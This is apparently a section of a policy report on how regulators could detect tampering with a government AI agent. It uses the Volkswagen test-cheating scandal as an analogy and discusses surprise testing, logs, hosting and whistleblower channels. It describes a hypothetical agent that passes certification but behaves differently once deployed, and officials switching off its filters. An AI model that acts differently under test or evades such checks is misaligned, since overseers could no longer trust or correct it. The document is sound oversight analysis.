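The discovery came from outside the government. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, paid West Virginia University to measure how clean modern diesel cars were in everyday use. In 2013 the university's researchers put portable measuring equipment in three cars and drove them on Californian roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs, and a Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed within it. When the researchers tested the same two Volkswagens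 in a California regulator's laboratory, both met the limit.

The researchers published their figures in May 2014 without knowing the cause. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year. It admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators threatened not to approve its 2016 diesel models. The US Environmental Protection Agency said about 482,000 cars in the country had the software and could emit up to 40 times the limit. Worldwide, about 11 million cars had it. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty to American criminal charges and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion fine.

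The Environmental Protection Agency told manufacturers that it would also test cars under normal driving conditions, and in 2017 the European Union began requiring road tests to approve new models.

A certificate from a known test should not be the only evidence used to evaluate government AI. An examiner should also send requests to the installed agent at unannounced times, through the same channel that employees use, and compare the results with those from certification. A large difference would justify an investigation even if the examiner could not explain it. Regulators also need a way to make the operator explain the difference. Car regulators could refuse to approve new models, and Congress could similarly suspend an AI agent's access to the tax database until the agency provided an explanation.

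Independent testing would be harder to arrange for government AI than for a Volkswagen, which anyone can rent and drive. Nobody outside the tax agency can send requests to its agent, so a statute would have to give examiners a right of access.

### Logs, notices and hosting

Logs can show when someone switched off a filter, whose account made the change and what the agent did afterwards. They cover the whole period between tests, so they could reveal a change that lasted only a weekend. But they have to be kept long enough for somebody to read them.

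GSA's clause would preserve only some of the evidence. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) says the clause leaves metadata and logs out of its definition of "Data Outputs," so its rules on government data may not cover all of a vendor's own logs. Legal 500 reports that vendors must preserve evidence of a security incident for 90 days. When a contract ends, however, they must permanently delete anything they customised for the government, including fine-tuned weights, unless the contracting officer directs otherwise in writing. If a vendor had fine-tuned the tax agent to obey the official, the altered weights could be deleted when the contract ended. A statute could require the vendor to give a sealed copy to an inspector general first.

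Under the clause, the vendor sends notices only to the agency, so outsiders would not learn from them about a change that the agency itself had requested. MeriTalk reports that the vendor must inform the contracting officer of a material breach of the clause within 72 hours, but this notice also goes only to the agency.

Where the model runs largely determines who else could notice a change. Some government systems are air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to outside networks.

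| | Vendor hosts the model | Agency hosts the model | Air-gapped system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered weights | Vendor's engineers; the agency, through a notice, a test or attestation | Agency's technicians | A small group with security clearances |
| New system prompt | Agency staff who manage it; the vendor, if it has access and checks | Agency's technicians | The same small group |
| Filter switched off | Whoever runs the filter, either the vendor or the agency | Agency's technicians | The same small group |
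| Examiner from outside | Can test remotely with an account and check attestation reports | Needs the agency's cooperation or a legal right of access | Needs a clearance and usually a visit |

The removal is most likely to be detected if the vendor hosts the model, because people at two organisations could notice it. The vendor's staff might not see the official's order, but they would know if someone had asked them to change the weights or a filter on their servers.

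An air gap protects secrets and keeps hackers out, but it also keeps out the vendor, as Anthropic told the court in its dispute with the Defense Department. An examiner with a clearance could still visit the site to calculate the hashes and run surprise tests, or the system could produce attestation reports for someone to take off-site on a disk. Congress would have to require such checks in advance, because an agency is unlikely to invite an examiner after removing the limits.

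### People who report what they know

Technical evidence may show that somebody switched off the case-number filter on Friday night, but it rarely shows why. The technician who did it may have heard the official mention his critics. Under the draft offence, testimony about that remark could make the difference between a civil penalty and prison.

Federal law already protects many whistleblowers. Section 2302(b)(8) of title 5 forbids managers from punishing most civil servants for reporting what they reasonably believe is a violation of law. A similar statute protects employees of federal contractors, so it could cover a vendor's engineer, though not one who works for an intelligence agency.

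Tax secrecy would not necessarily stop the technician from showing someone the evidence. Section 6103(f)(5) of the tax code lets anyone who has had authorised access to returns give them to Congress's tax committees if he believes they may reveal misconduct or abuse of taxpayers. Two IRS investigators used this provision in 2023 to complain about the handling of an inquiry into President Joe Biden's son Hunter. A technician who manages only the filter may never have had such access, but he could still describe the order without revealing anyone's return.

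But where AI has replaced the clerks who would have known about the search, this technician may be the only witness, so automatic records matter more.

### Who can receive evidence about secret work?

If the agent handles classified information, an employee who gives the evidence to a journalist may be committing a crime. The law allows the employee to give it to a few recipients with the necessary clearances, but each has weaknesses.

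Inspectors general are usually the easiest to reach, since they work inside the agencies. But the defence secretary can stop his department's inspector general from investigating intelligence matters or operational plans if he considers this necessary for national security. He must then give his reasons to congressional committees, so they would at least learn that he had blocked an investigation.

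Congress's intelligence committees can read classified evidence and are independent of the President. Intelligence employees can report an "urgent concern" to them through an inspector general, who passes it to the head of the agency, who has seven days to forward it. In 2019 an inspector general received a complaint about President Trump's phone call with the president of Ukraine and found it credible, but the acting director of national intelligence, on the Justice Department's advice, did not forward it on time. The committees found out because the inspector general told them the complaint existed. President Trump dismissed the inspector general the following April.

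For the most sensitive covert operations, the President can also limit notice to eight congressional leaders instead of the full committees. Those leaders seldom have the time or the technical staff to check whether a model's settings have changed.

Judges can examine classified evidence in private, and the secret court that approves national security surveillance does so routinely. It faced a similar problem with the National Security Agency's phone records programme. The court had allowed the agency to search the records only for phone numbers with a reasonable, documented link to terrorism. In January 2009 the Justice Department told the court that an automated system had been comparing new records every day with a list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 met that standard. The practice had gone on since 2006. Judge Reggie Walton ordered the agency to seek the court's approval for each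 search, a restriction that lasted about six months.

The court had the power to act, but for more than two years it relied on the agency's inaccurate descriptions of its own software. Attestation reports sent straight to the court could have shown which program was running. Someone with technical knowledge would still have had to read that program and notice that it did not follow the court's rule. Congress could give the court its own technical staff to do this, and send copies of the reports to the intelligence committees so that someone else would have them if one recipient ignored them.
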